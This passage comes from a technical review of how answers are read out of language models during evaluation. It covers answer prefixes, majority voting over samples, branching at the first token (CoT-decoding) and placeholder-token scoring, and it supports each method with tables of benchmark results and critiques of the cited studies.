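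The largest loss was on Moral Stories, a test of everyday moral decisions, where Gemma-7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. Part of this loss came from the wording of the prefix. Across ten different prefixes, Gemma-7B averaged 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, which is still well below the 77.5% it scored without a prefix. Zephyr-7B lost 2.2 points on OpenBookQA, and Qwen-2-7B lost 2.2 on MC-TACO, a test about the timing of events.

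The prefix can also make a letter less likely to come next. On Social IQa, a test of social situations, Ministral-8B's validity rate fell from 94.3% to 71.5%, and the share of questions on which its most likely token was the correct letter fell from 71.9% to 56.7%. The bare space at the end of the prefix may be the cause. When the evaluator compared only the letters, accuracy rose slightly, from 74.7% to 75.9%, so the prefix had not damaged how the model ranked them against each other.

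An evaluator can catch both problems by trying several prefixes on a small labelled sample and checking the validity rate as well as the accuracy. The choice of wording often matters less than it did for Gemma-7B on Moral Stories. Across the ten wordings that Cappelletti and colleagues tried, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy averaged 66.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

### Does the prefix change what is being measured?

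A prefix can make the label easier to read, but it also makes the model answer immediately, in a form it might not have used otherwise. The answer after the prefix could therefore differ from the one the model would have written without it.

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection. It tested three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning mode turned off, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In the first condition, the models could write freely before answering. In the second, they were prompted to answer directly without reasoning. In the third, the reply began with "The answer is" and an opened answer box.

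| Type of question | Free to write first (%) | Told to answer directly (%) | Prefilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Open answer, school and competition mathematics | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

On multiple choice, the instruction lowered the score by 5 points, and the prefix lowered it by almost 13 more. The loss of reasoning can explain only part of the additional drop, because the instruction had already removed most of the reasoning. Across all six models in the study, only 5.4% of multiple-choice replies under that instruction contained visible reasoning.

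The scoring rule probably explains some of the rest. Lei and colleagues counted only the first box, so models got no credit for correcting their answer later in the reply. Some models left the box empty or never closed it, and others started reasoning inside it. In these cases the extractor failed to find the label, as any extractor can. Comparing the probabilities of the letters at the start of the box would avoid some of these failures, though Lei and colleagues don't report that comparison.

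These results seem to contradict those of Cappelletti and colleagues because the two studies use different baselines. Cappelletti and colleagues mainly compared prefilling with next-token scoring without a prefix, which often reads a position where the model wouldn't have put its answer. Lei and colleagues compared it with the models' own written answers. Cappelletti and colleagues also tested free text, using a larger Llama model to extract the answers. Prefilling did about as well as free text on most benchmarks, but noticeably worse on MathQA and ARC-Challenge, which require more reasoning. Prefilling is therefore a good fix for next-token scoring, but it can underestimate a model that benefits from writing something before it answers.

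Two methods can be similarly accurate yet give different answers to individual questions, as the figures for Llama 2 7B showed. Cappelletti and colleagues compare accuracy, so their results don't show how often a prefilled answer matches the written answer to the same question. An evaluator who wants to use prefilling as a substitute for the written answer, to save compute, would need to measure directly how often the two differ.

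Changing a model's opening words doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and then let them continue freely. Gemma 4 31B placed almost all of its probability on a single first token, but it was nearly as accurate when it had to start with one of the others. A base model's accuracy fell more, from 70.0% with its most likely first token to 55.3% with the twentieth. For recent instruction-tuned models, the risk seems to come mainly from openings that make the model answer immediately after the question.

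Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that frontier models sometimes recognise that they didn't write an inserted opening, or return to their usual answer after it. Those openings argued for an option that the model normally rejected, so a neutral phrase such as "The answer is" should cause less trouble. The result is still another reason to compare prefilled answers with free text on a sample.

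The objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. A film review or a factual question rarely needs much working out, so the prefix mostly removes a preamble. In mathematics, the prefix removes the working steps that produce the answer. In an opinion survey, it also keeps the model from declining, so the result shows which option the model favours when it has to choose. That may be worth knowing, but it is the wrong figure for predicting what users will see.

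When the position of the label is the only problem, an evaluator can read the probabilities later in the reply, where the label appears. *The First Token Knows* (2026) lets the model write its reply under greedy decoding, skips punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", and reads the probabilities at the first token of the actual answer. For a classifier, this means comparing the probabilities of the label words at the point where the model was about to name one. This method takes a few more model runs than using a prefix and depends on finding that point correctly. It also reads the probabilities only along the path that greedy decoding followed.

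## Combining several continuations instead of one

An exact sum over every generation path takes far too many model runs, but a program can estimate it from a limited number of generated texts. It can sample the texts at random and take a vote, or force the model to start in several different ways and compare the results.

### What a majority vote estimates

The voting method is called self-consistency, a name from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. A program samples m texts for the same question, extracts an answer from each, and returns the most common answer. If r is everything the model writes before its answer, the share of texts with answer a estimates

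P(a | x) = Σ P(r, a | x), with the sum over all r

A marginal label probability is computed at one position, but this sum counts an answer wherever the extractor finds it, so it also includes the extractor's mistakes. The sampling settings also affect each answer's share of the samples. At a temperature of 0.7, which Wang and colleagues used for their largest model, the shares reflect a sharpened version of the model's distribution.

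If the true share of an answer is p, the standard error of its estimate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / m)

With a true share of 0.6 and 40 texts, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.24 / 40), or about 0.08, so the observed share will usually fall between 0.45 and 0.75. The table assumes two labels with true shares of 0.6 and 0.4, ties broken at random, and the 28 tokens per text that Qian and colleagues measured on IMDb.

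| Texts | Standard error | Chance that the vote returns the more probable label | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 60% | 28 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 65% | 84 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 73% | 280 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 90% | 1,120 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 98% | 2,800 |

Adding more texts makes the vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. If there are two labels and the correct one appears in 40% of the model's texts, a vote among 40 texts returns it only 10% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

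With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are all different. This happens easily in arithmetic, where many wrong numbers are possible. When a film review can only be labelled positive or negative, all the wrong votes go to the same label, so the correct one needs more than half.

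The original results from Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. With worked examples in the prompt, combining 40 texts per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

Weighting each vote by the probability of the whole text cut the GSM8K score to 59.9%. Sampling already produces texts in proportion to their probability, so this weighting counts the probability twice. It also favours short texts, and correcting for length brought the score back to 74.1%, about the same as the plain vote.

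### Why three samples did not help on LLaMA2

Qian and colleagues tested a vote among three continuations on LLaMA2-70B. It averaged 45.6% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 46.7% for plain generation. A vote among only three continuations can't help much, since even when each has a 60% chance of being right, the vote is right only 65% of the time. It also can't produce a label if none of the three continuations contains one.

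The average hides differences between the datasets:

| Dataset | Plain generation (%) | Vote among three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 47.9 | 53.1 |
| SST-2 | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| Amazon | 49.2 | 53.3 |
| ISEAR | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| Yahoo | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| AG News | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| DBpedia | 66.4 | 56.4 |

The vote did better on the reviews and the descriptions of emotions, and worse on all three topic datasets. Those datasets have 4 to 14 topics, so three texts can easily give three different classes, which leaves no majority.

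The choice of prompts may explain more of the results than the voting does. Accuracy with voting had an average standard deviation of 28 points across prompts, against 12 for plain generation. The voting accuracies are all multiples of 1/1,024, which suggests four prompts per dataset, compared with three for plain generation. One prompt that almost never produced a label would account for the large spread. On IMDb, for example, three prompts near 70% and one near 4% would give the reported average and standard deviation. With so few prompts, a one-point difference in accuracy is not evidence for or against voting.

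### When more votes make the answer worse

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Voting among the answers gave lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

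Both results are possible because the losses were more common but the gains were larger. If the correct option has a share of 0.10 and a wrong one has 0.60, the vote loses about 10 points on that question. If the correct option has 0.40 and the other three have 0.20 each, the vote gains almost 60 points. A benchmark score depends on the average, but someone who needs the answer to one hard question can't assume that more samples will help.

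A large vote share is not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Voting has fewer errors to correct when the model is stronger. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that combining 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 98% to 99.6%, using about 15 times as many tokens. Loo merged the answers with a second model instead of counting votes, so this isn't a pure test of voting, but any method could have added at most two percentage points.

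### Branching at the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, replaced random sampling with a deliberate choice of openings. Their method, CoT-decoding, takes its name from "chain of thought", a common term for written reasoning. It works as follows:

1. Put the question after "Q:" and end the prompt with "A:".
2. Run the model once and take the ten most probable first tokens.
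3. Continue from each of them with greedy decoding, which gives ten paths.
4. Find the answer in each path, for example the last number or the last label word.
5. At each token of the answer, subtract the second-highest probability from the highest, and average these gaps.
6. Add up the scores of all paths with the same answer, and return the answer with the largest total.

For path k, the score in step 5 is

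Δₖ = (1 / |answer|) × Σ [p(most probable token) − p(second most probable token)], with the sum over the answer's tokens

A score near 1 means that the model gave each answer token a probability close to 1, given the text before it. A score near 0 means that another token was almost as probable.

One of their test questions asks whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. They print these paths from PaLM-2 Large, numbered from 0 for the most probable first token:

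| Path | Text | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | "Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year." | odd | 0.117 |
| 1 | "Even" | even | 0.207 |
| 2 | "Odd" | odd | 0.198 |
| 3 | "1964, an even year." | even | 0.949 |
| 4 | "He was born in an even year." | even | 0.000 |
| 7 | "Cage was born in 1964, an even year." | even | 0.978 |

The total is 2.13 for "even" and 0.32 for "odd", so the method returns the correct answer where greedy decoding was wrong. Almost all of the total for "even" comes from the two paths that state the year first. These sums illustrate the calculation using six selected paths out of ten. Each of the four missing paths could add as much as 1 to either total, so the result over all ten may differ.

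A plain vote over the printed paths would also have returned "even", by four to two. On another question, about the price of 16 glasses, the two rules give different answers. Four of the five printed paths give $60, and their scores add up to 0.18. The fifth works through the discount and reaches the correct $64 with a score of 0.994.

The total does not weight paths by the probability of their first tokens, even if one path's first token was a hundred times less probable than another's, so it does not estimate the answer's probability. A path with reasoning that random sampling would almost never produce can therefore decide the result.

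### Results, and why sampling and beam search did worse

Wang and Zhou compared several ways of choosing one path from PaLM-2 Large's ten. Year parity is the even-or-odd question asked about 100 celebrities.

| Method | Year parity (%) | First 100 GSM8K questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 57 | 44 |
| Ten paths, most probable text | 55 | 37 |
| Ten paths, most probable text after correcting for length | 57 | 51 |
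| Ten paths, largest gap at the answer | 95 | 72 |

Generating ten paths did little to improve accuracy without using the gap to choose between them. Summing the scores for each answer raised accuracy only slightly more. On the full GSM8K test set, greedy decoding scored 34.8%, the single best path 63.2% and the summed scores 64.1%.

Other decoding methods did much worse on GSM8K with the base version of Mistral-7B:

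| Decoding method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 4.9 |
| Top-p sampling | 6.4 |
| Beam search | 6.7 |
| Temperature sampling | 7.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 |
| Majority vote among ten samples | 12.9 |
| Branching at the first token | 25.1 |

Wang and Zhou attribute the poor results of sampling to the model's strong tendency to answer immediately. Most samples begin in much the same way, so ten of them may contain no reasoning. Sampling also adds randomness at every later token, where one wrong digit can spoil the calculation. Branching, by contrast, varies only the first token and decodes greedily after that.

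Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and drops the less probable ones. This can favor a short direct answer, which is often more probable than a page of working. The drop from 44% to 37% when the most probable of the ten paths was chosen suggests the same problem.

### Replications and successors

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on three models in *GCoT-Decoding*. The gains on GSM8K held up, but results were mixed on Sports Understanding, a yes-or-no task about whether a sentence on sport is plausible. Of their tasks, this is the closest to ordinary classification.

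| Model | GSM8K, greedy (%) | GSM8K, branching (%) | Sports, greedy (%) | Sports, branching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 21.9 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 11.6 | 25.4 | 61.2 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 36.3 | 51.6 | 51.0 |

Wang and Zhou had also found no gain on this task with PaLM-2 Large, whose score fell from 58.8% to 58.0%. Neither study tested film reviews or news topics, so there is little reason to expect gains like those on GSM8K in that kind of classification.

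The method also depends on identifying the answer correctly in the generated text. When Luo and colleagues appended "So the answer is:" and scored what followed, instead of taking the last number or label in the text, accuracy on Sports Understanding fell by 5 to 12 points. On the arithmetic tasks, it often fell almost to the level of greedy decoding. For tasks with two fixed answers, Wang and Zhou had more success comparing the total probability of "yes" and "true" with that of "no" and "false", which prevents a high-confidence "We don't know" from being selected.

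Luo and colleagues' version spreads its ten openings further down the list of candidate first tokens, because neighbouring openings often lead to the same mistake. On 100 GSM8K questions where the first path was wrong, the second was right 8 times and the tenth 44 times. Their version also goes back and tries other tokens where the model's confidence drops, and it groups answers by meaning. It raised Llama-3.1-8B to 41.7% on GSM8K but did worse than the original method on the other two models.

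*Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) applies the same score to programming when the model is uncertain, and *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses it in a training method.

### Does branching reveal an ability or add one?

Wang and Zhou conclude that base models can already reason and that greedy decoding hides this ability. They added no training, worked examples or instruction to reason, which supports their conclusion. PaLM-2 Large must have held most of the birth years in its weights, since the prompt didn't include them.

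The presence of a correct path would be weak evidence, because ten random guesses on an even-or-odd question would include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time. But the method picks its answer without using the answer key, and choosing among random guesses this way would be right only half the time. A score of 95% therefore means the model's probabilities contained the information needed to pick the right path.

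The argument against the method is that it adds computation as well as a selection rule. To answer "even" immediately, the model must recall the year and work out its parity before it writes anything. If a path starts with "1964", the year is already in the text and the model only has to work out the parity. Generating ten such paths also takes at least ten times as many runs of the model as a single direct answer, and more if the paths are longer. The 95% score therefore measures the model and this procedure together.

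An instruction to reason step by step can produce the same computation with less decoding. With this instruction, PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1% on GSM8K from a single greedy text, compared with 64.1% from ten branched paths without it. Mistral-7B did better with branching (25.3%) than with the instruction (17.5%). Combining the two gave the best results on both models, 87.0% for PaLM-2 Large and 48.4% for Mistral-7B.

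Branching also helps less when the task is too hard for the model. PaLM-2 Large had to track whether a coin was still heads up after a series of possible flips. Branching raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. The model often wrote out the steps but lost track of the coin. The smaller gain suggests that branching can't create the ability to do the task by itself.

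The 57% score on year parity seriously underestimates what PaLM-2 Large can do. But it is the right figure for predicting how the model will perform in a product that uses greedy decoding and a bare question, where 95% would be misleading.

Finding a reasoned path doesn't always help. In *Token Signature*, Liu, Xu and Li (2025) compared step-by-step and direct answers from Llama-3.2-3B. The step-by-step answers did 63.8 points better on GSM8K but 13.1 points worse on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. A score that favours reasoned paths could make answers worse on such a task.

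### Models that already reason

Branching was most useful for models that tended to answer at once. In 2024, instruction tuning had already reduced Mistral-7B's gain on GSM8K from 15.2 points to 7.0, although the instruction-tuned version still gained 28.7 points on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic test. A model trained to reason also writes out its working under greedy decoding, so searching for an opening that triggers reasoning helps little. The small effect of forced first tokens on Gemma 4 31B, described earlier, is consistent with this.

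The confidence score probably also loses most of its value. In Wang and Zhou's check of 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the paths with the largest gap contained written reasoning, so the score worked in large part by separating answers with reasoning from answers without it. When every path contains reasoning, the score has to separate good reasoning from bad, which is much harder.

Bahuguna measured a similar gap on Qwen2.5-7B, where every sample included reasoning. Even in samples whose answer differed from the majority's, the log-probability of the chosen letter typically exceeded that of the next most likely letter by at least 20.4, or odds of about 700 million to one. Among samples for the same question, large gaps were no more common in correct samples than in incorrect ones.

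Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested confidence-weighted voting on eight open-weight models, four of them in a reasoning mode. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model was significantly better than a plain majority vote. For Qwen3-8B, a high log-probability at the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

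The plain vote still helps reasoning models a little. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, removing about a quarter of the errors in both cases. Reasoning also made wrong answers more alike, which makes them harder to outvote. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond, it raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched from 65% to 77%.

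Greedy decoding can still be a poor choice for such models, though for a different reason. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling, without voting, on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Averaged over eight benchmarks, greedy decoding scored 6.9 points lower than sampling on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 6.1 lower on Skywork-OR1-32B, but 0.3 higher on QwQ-32B. Many of the largest losses were in programming. These models reason under either method, so the losses can't come from a missing reasoning path. They may come from repetition, which earlier research found to be common in highly probable text.

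## Reading later positions with placeholder tokens

Sampling forty texts, or branching into ten, takes many model runs because the model must write each text before a program can read it. Placeholding Parallel Prediction, a method from Qian and colleagues, reads later positions in a single run without generating any text. It appends meaningless tokens to the prompt and reads the label probabilities after each one.

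### From an unknown prefix to a placeholder

The derivation starts from the marginal label probability, written here for any position i:

P(xₙ₊ᵢ = c | x) = Σ P(xₙ … xₙ₊ᵢ₋₁ | x) × P(xₙ₊ᵢ = c | x, xₙ … xₙ₊ᵢ₋₁), with the sum over all prefixes in Vⁱ

At position 0 there is no prefix, and the formula reduces to next-token scoring. At later positions, it gives the probability of the label for someone who knows the prompt but not the i tokens after it. The method puts a placeholder token, PH, where each unknown token would be:

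P(xₙ₊ᵢ = c | x) ≈ P(xₙ₊ᵢ = c | x, PH, …, PH), with i placeholders

For LLaMA2, Qian and colleagues used the tokeniser's token for unknown words and unreadable characters because it takes up a position but has no meaning of its own.

A single forward pass gives the predictions for all positions because LLaMA2 is a causal transformer, so each output depends only on the current token and those before it. The model computes a next-token distribution after every input token, although next-token scoring uses only the last one. If the input ends in k placeholders, the last k + 1 outputs are the predictions for positions 0 to k.

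The first line of the derivation is exact, but the second is a guess about how the model behaves. A placeholder is a specific token, and the model predicts what would follow that token in a document. After "It is" and an unreadable character, a likely continuation might be another unreadable character. Ordinary training doesn't make this prediction equal to the average over all the words that could have stood in the placeholder's position.

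### The algorithm and its two rules

Here is the method as pseudocode:

```
input: prompt tokens x of length n, label words C, k placeholders

y = x followed by k copies of PH
D = model(y)                    # one run, a distribution after every token
for i = 0 to k:
    for each c in C:
        score[i][c] = probability of c in D after n + i tokens

# Rule for the 13B model: one position, proportional to input length
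i = round(tan(angle) × n)
return the c with the largest score[i][c]

# Rule for the 70B model: a vote over the first m positions
for i = 0 to m - 1:
    correct score[i] for label bias
    position i votes for the c with the largest corrected score
return the c with the most votes
```

The paper does not specify how the 70B model's votes are counted, so the simplest interpretation is one vote per position. The experiments used k = 512, which gives 513 positions, though Qian and colleagues note that this many were unnecessary.

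The two rules came from plots of accuracy by position and text length. On LLaMA2-13B, the positions that worked well moved further out as the input grew, so the rule multiplies the input length by a slope. On LLaMA2-70B, these positions stayed the same at every length. Qian and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have learned from a larger one during later training and acquired reasoning patterns that depend on input length. They did not test this explanation, and treat the difference as an observed fact.

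### Accuracy and spread across prompts

The test covered the seven datasets described earlier. According to the main text, each dataset had over 30 prompts, but the appendix lists between 27 (DBpedia) and 46 (ISEAR). Each cell shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across prompts in brackets.

| Dataset | 13B, next token | 13B, placeholders | 70B, next token | 70B, placeholders |
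|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 68.1 (10.0) | 82.4 (0.2) | 61.6 (7.3) | 75.9 (7.2) |
| Amazon | 65.4 (9.9) | 81.6 (0.7) | 61.1 (4.7) | 78.7 (6.4) |
| SST-2 | 63.2 (10.0) | 80.1 (1.8) | 57.3 (6.1) | 71.1 (8.4) |
| AG News | 55.8 (12.7) | 80.5 (0.7) | 48.2 (15.4) | 80.1 (3.3) |
| DBpedia | 64.4 (9.7) | 64.5 (0.5) | 70.0 (7.4) | 73.0 (4.7) |
| Yahoo | 41.9 (9.7) | 50.5 (0.7) | 37.7 (12.1) | 50.7 (5.4) |
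| ISEAR | 36.8 (9.4) | 41.6 (1.8) | 36.9 (9.4) | 43.2 (6.5) |
| Average | 56.5 (10.2) | 68.7 (0.9) | 53.3 (9.0) | 67.5 (6.0) |

The most striking result is on the 13B model, where placeholders reduced the spread so much that the choice of prompt made almost no difference. Bias correction had barely reduced it. On the 70B model, the spread hardly changed on IMDb and rose by more than a third on Amazon and SST-2.

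Accuracy gains also vary widely across datasets. AG News accounts for almost a third of the total gain on each model. On DBpedia, the 13B model gained only 0.08 points, although its spread across prompts fell from 9.7 to 0.5. With placeholders, good and bad prompts alike scored close to the previous average, so if the next-token accuracies were roughly symmetric, about half of the prompts did better without placeholders.

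LLaMA2-70B still did worse than LLaMA2-13B on all three review datasets. The larger model is unlikely to understand film reviews less well than the smaller one, so even this readout probably misses some of what the larger model can do.

When given only the text and the placeholders, without a prompt, the 13B model had an average accuracy of 68.7%, the same as with written prompts. The 70B model's average fell from 67.7% to 66.7%. The largest loss was on SST-2, from 71.2% to 65.3%. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method greatly reduces the need for prompt engineering, which fairly describes the 13B results.

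### Where the settings came from

The angle for the 13B model and the number of voting positions for the 70B model vary by dataset. The paper uses η for both the angle, in degrees, and the number of positions. The third column below gives the estimated position that each angle implies for an input of average length, using lengths inferred from the paper's compute figures.

| Dataset | Angle, 13B | Approximate position, 13B | Voting positions, 70B |
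|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6° | 3 | 7 |
| ISEAR | 8° | 4 | 5 |
| Amazon | 4° | 8 | 17 |
| AG News | 59° | 105 | 497 |
| DBpedia | 62° | 160 | 4 |
| IMDb | 37° | 240 | 42 |
| Yahoo | 65° | 300 | 4 |

Qian and colleagues mention no validation set, so they most likely chose these settings by their accuracy on the test texts. Most of the test sets contain thousands of texts, so random noise is a small concern. The bigger problem is that a zero-shot user has no labels, so they couldn't have found 59° for AG News or 65° for Yahoo.

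The comparison also favours the placeholder method, because its results use the best setting for each dataset while the next-token results are averages over all prompts, including weak ones such as "Just". Someone with labelled texts could instead use them to choose a prompt. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 30 prompts would be about two standard deviations above the average. On the 13B model, this would put next-token scoring ahead on all seven datasets, with about 88% on IMDb and 84% on DBpedia. These figures are rough, since real accuracies probably cluster below some upper limit. They still suggest that the placeholder method's value lies in avoiding a bad prompt when there are no labels to identify a good one.

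A fairer test applies one setting to every dataset. Qian and colleagues plot this and report that accuracy is highest, and the spread smallest, at a setting of about 5. Any setting between 0 and 60 beat next-token scoring overall. They print no accuracies for the common setting, so the size of the gain is unclear. On the 13B model, accuracy should fall between 56.5% and 68.7% if the settings in the table were the best ones. The value 5 also came from the same test sets, but choosing one value for all seven datasets leaves much less room for tuning than choosing one for each.

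They mention a possible way to choose a position without labels. When they used a vote over all 513 positions in place of the true labels, the plots of good and bad positions looked similar to those made with real labels. They didn't pursue this, but it would be worth testing because it would remove the main objection to the per-dataset settings.

### What the 70B gain contains

On the 13B model, the method only reads one later position, so comparing it with the next token isolates the effect of position. The 70B rule reads later positions, takes a vote and corrects for label bias, so a difference from the next token could come from any of these changes.

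Bias correction at the next token raised the average to 56.3% at best, so the other 11.2 points come from later positions and voting together. Even choosing the best next-token result for each dataset, with or without correction, gives an average of only 57.4%, about 10 points below the placeholder method.

Most of that remaining advantage comes from AG News (30 points), Amazon (17) and Yahoo (10). On the other four datasets it is between 2.6 and 4.1 points. Qian and colleagues don't report results for the vote without the correction, or for a single corrected position without the vote, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from each.

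### Compute

The method always takes one model run, but the run gets longer. With the common setting of 5, the extra arithmetic on IMDb is about 9% for the 13B model and 2% for the 70B model. The settings used for the headline results require more. On Yahoo, the 13B model needed 11.8 trillion operations per text instead of 3.7 trillion. On AG News, the 70B model needed 73.3 trillion instead of 8.2 trillion, almost nine times as many.

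When the program reuses its earlier work, generating a token takes about as much arithmetic as processing a placeholder, so generating 47 tokens on AG News takes far less arithmetic than processing 497 placeholders. The placeholders are still likely to be faster per operation, because the hardware can process them all at once but has to generate tokens one at a time.

### Do the scores estimate the marginal probability?

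Qian and colleagues say their method simulates "comprehensive sampling of generation paths", but they never compare the placeholder scores with marginals estimated from sampled texts. Their evidence is classification accuracy, which depends only on how the scores rank the labels, so the scores can classify well without being close to the marginals.

They do give an equation for an ideal placeholder:

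P(y | x, PH) = Σᵥ P(v | x) × P(y | x, v)

The left side is the model's prediction for token y after one placeholder, and the right side is the marginal probability of y at position 1. In the invented review from earlier, an ideal placeholder after "It is" would give the marginals, 0.23 for "good" and 0.03 for "bad", in one run.

Qian and colleagues propose training an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, to satisfy this equation. One embedding would have to satisfy it for every possible prompt, so in practice training could only make the error small. The equation also covers only the first later position. To get position 2 right, the model would need to make sensible predictions after a placeholder followed by a real token, which the equation does not require. The unknown-word token was not trained this way.

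The missing check takes a manageable amount of compute at position 1. In *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025) computed the sum directly for Pythia and Llama 3 models. They included only the tokens that make up the top 99% of the next-token distribution and rescaled the result. Predictions of the second token improved with model size and depended heavily on the kind of text. Translation suits the method because the source sentence limits the possible continuations.

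Mehra and colleagues then tried to get the same prediction in one run by training an extra output layer, called a head, for the second token. For German-to-English translation, the table shows how often the actual second token was among the five most probable.

| Pythia model | Sum over next tokens (%) | Trained head, other layers frozen (%) | Best joint training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 68.2 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
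| 1B | 73.0 | 59.0 | 62.3 |
| 1.4B | 76.0 | 57.3 | 64.2 |
| 2.8B | 77.7 | 60.7 | 66.7 |

Even after training, the shortcut did much worse than the sum. Mehra and colleagues think this is because the model's middle layers already specialise in the next token and discard information about later ones. A placeholder passes through every layer, so it may avoid some of this loss. Still, an untrained token is unlikely to match the sum when trained heads could not.

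### Why later positions might help

Qian and colleagues attribute the gain to the prompt's last words having less influence at later positions. Their plot of individual prompts supports this, since accuracies at positions 1 and 2 are higher and closer together than at position 0. The 13B settings are also consistent with this explanation, with a spread of 1.8 points on the two datasets read at about positions 3 and 4, and 0.7 points on Amazon, read at about position 8. Most of the prompt's influence therefore seems to disappear within a few tokens.

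This explanation works less well for IMDb, where the best position was around 240. A model asked for an opinion would normally have given it long before then, and later text might be about something else. The best position also differed between the two models. On Yahoo, the 13B model did best at about position 300 and the 70B model with the first four positions. If the scores depended on where the label tends to appear in a continuation, two models from the same family should differ less.

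At distant positions, the scores more likely reflect a general association between the text and the label word. For example, a document full of praise makes "good" more likely than "bad" almost anywhere after it. Such an association would also explain why removing the prompt makes so little difference. It fits the paper's account of zero-shot classification, in which a text belongs to the label closest to it in meaning.

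Sorting reviews or news requires only an association between the text and a label word. But a readout that hardly responds to the prompt can't respond to the question in it either. "Does this review recommend the film?" and "Does this review mention the music?" need different answers from the same text, and when the label words are "yes" and "no", only the prompt distinguishes the two tasks. Multiple-choice letters have the same problem, because "B" means nothing without the list of options. All seven datasets use label words with their own meaning, so the results don't show how well the readout would work on yes/no questions or multiple-choice tasks.

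The placeholders might also help by giving the model more computation before the readout. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested filler between a question and the word "Answer:". On questions that require recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The same filler before the question did not help, which suggests that the model uses the extra positions to process the preceding question.

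To separate extra computation from the other explanations, one could put the placeholders between the review and the prompt's final phrase and score the next token as usual. If accuracy rises as much as before, the extra computation is responsible. Qian and colleagues didn't run this test. Extra computation seems a less likely explanation for film reviews than for arithmetic, since judging a review's tone takes few intermediate steps.

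Filler can also lower accuracy. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) added several kinds of filler to multiple-choice questions. More than 64 padding tokens severely lowered accuracy on every model tested except Llama-3.1-8B, which has no padding token and uses its end-of-text token instead. That model did best with this filler and stayed well above its baseline even with 256 tokens. An evaluator applying the placeholder method to a new model would therefore need to test both the placeholder and the position.

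### Mask tokens on newer models

No published work appears to replicate the classification results on a newer model. The closest later systems use appended tokens to speed up text generation. They guess several tokens ahead in one run, check the guesses against the model's own next-token predictions, and keep those that match. The average number of tokens gained per run measures how well the model predicts later positions, and an average of 1 means that no guess was ever right.

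Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, used untrained mask tokens to predict later tokens with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For the mask, they used the average of the prompt's embeddings instead of an existing token. On Llama-3.1-8B, one mask and 29 guesses gave 1.73 tokens per run, so one of the guesses was right about 73% of the time. Newer models can therefore make useful predictions from a placeholder that wasn't used in their training.

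These predictions did not reach far ahead. With the same amount of computation, two masks gave 1.71 tokens per run and three gave 1.57, although more masks also left fewer guesses for each position. The choice of embedding had a small effect. With two masks, the prompt average gave 1.71 tokens per run, random embeddings 1.69 and copies of recent tokens 1.67. Goel and colleagues also had to filter out repeats of the previous token, which masks often predicted. These repeats would matter for a classifier if the prompt's last words included a label word.

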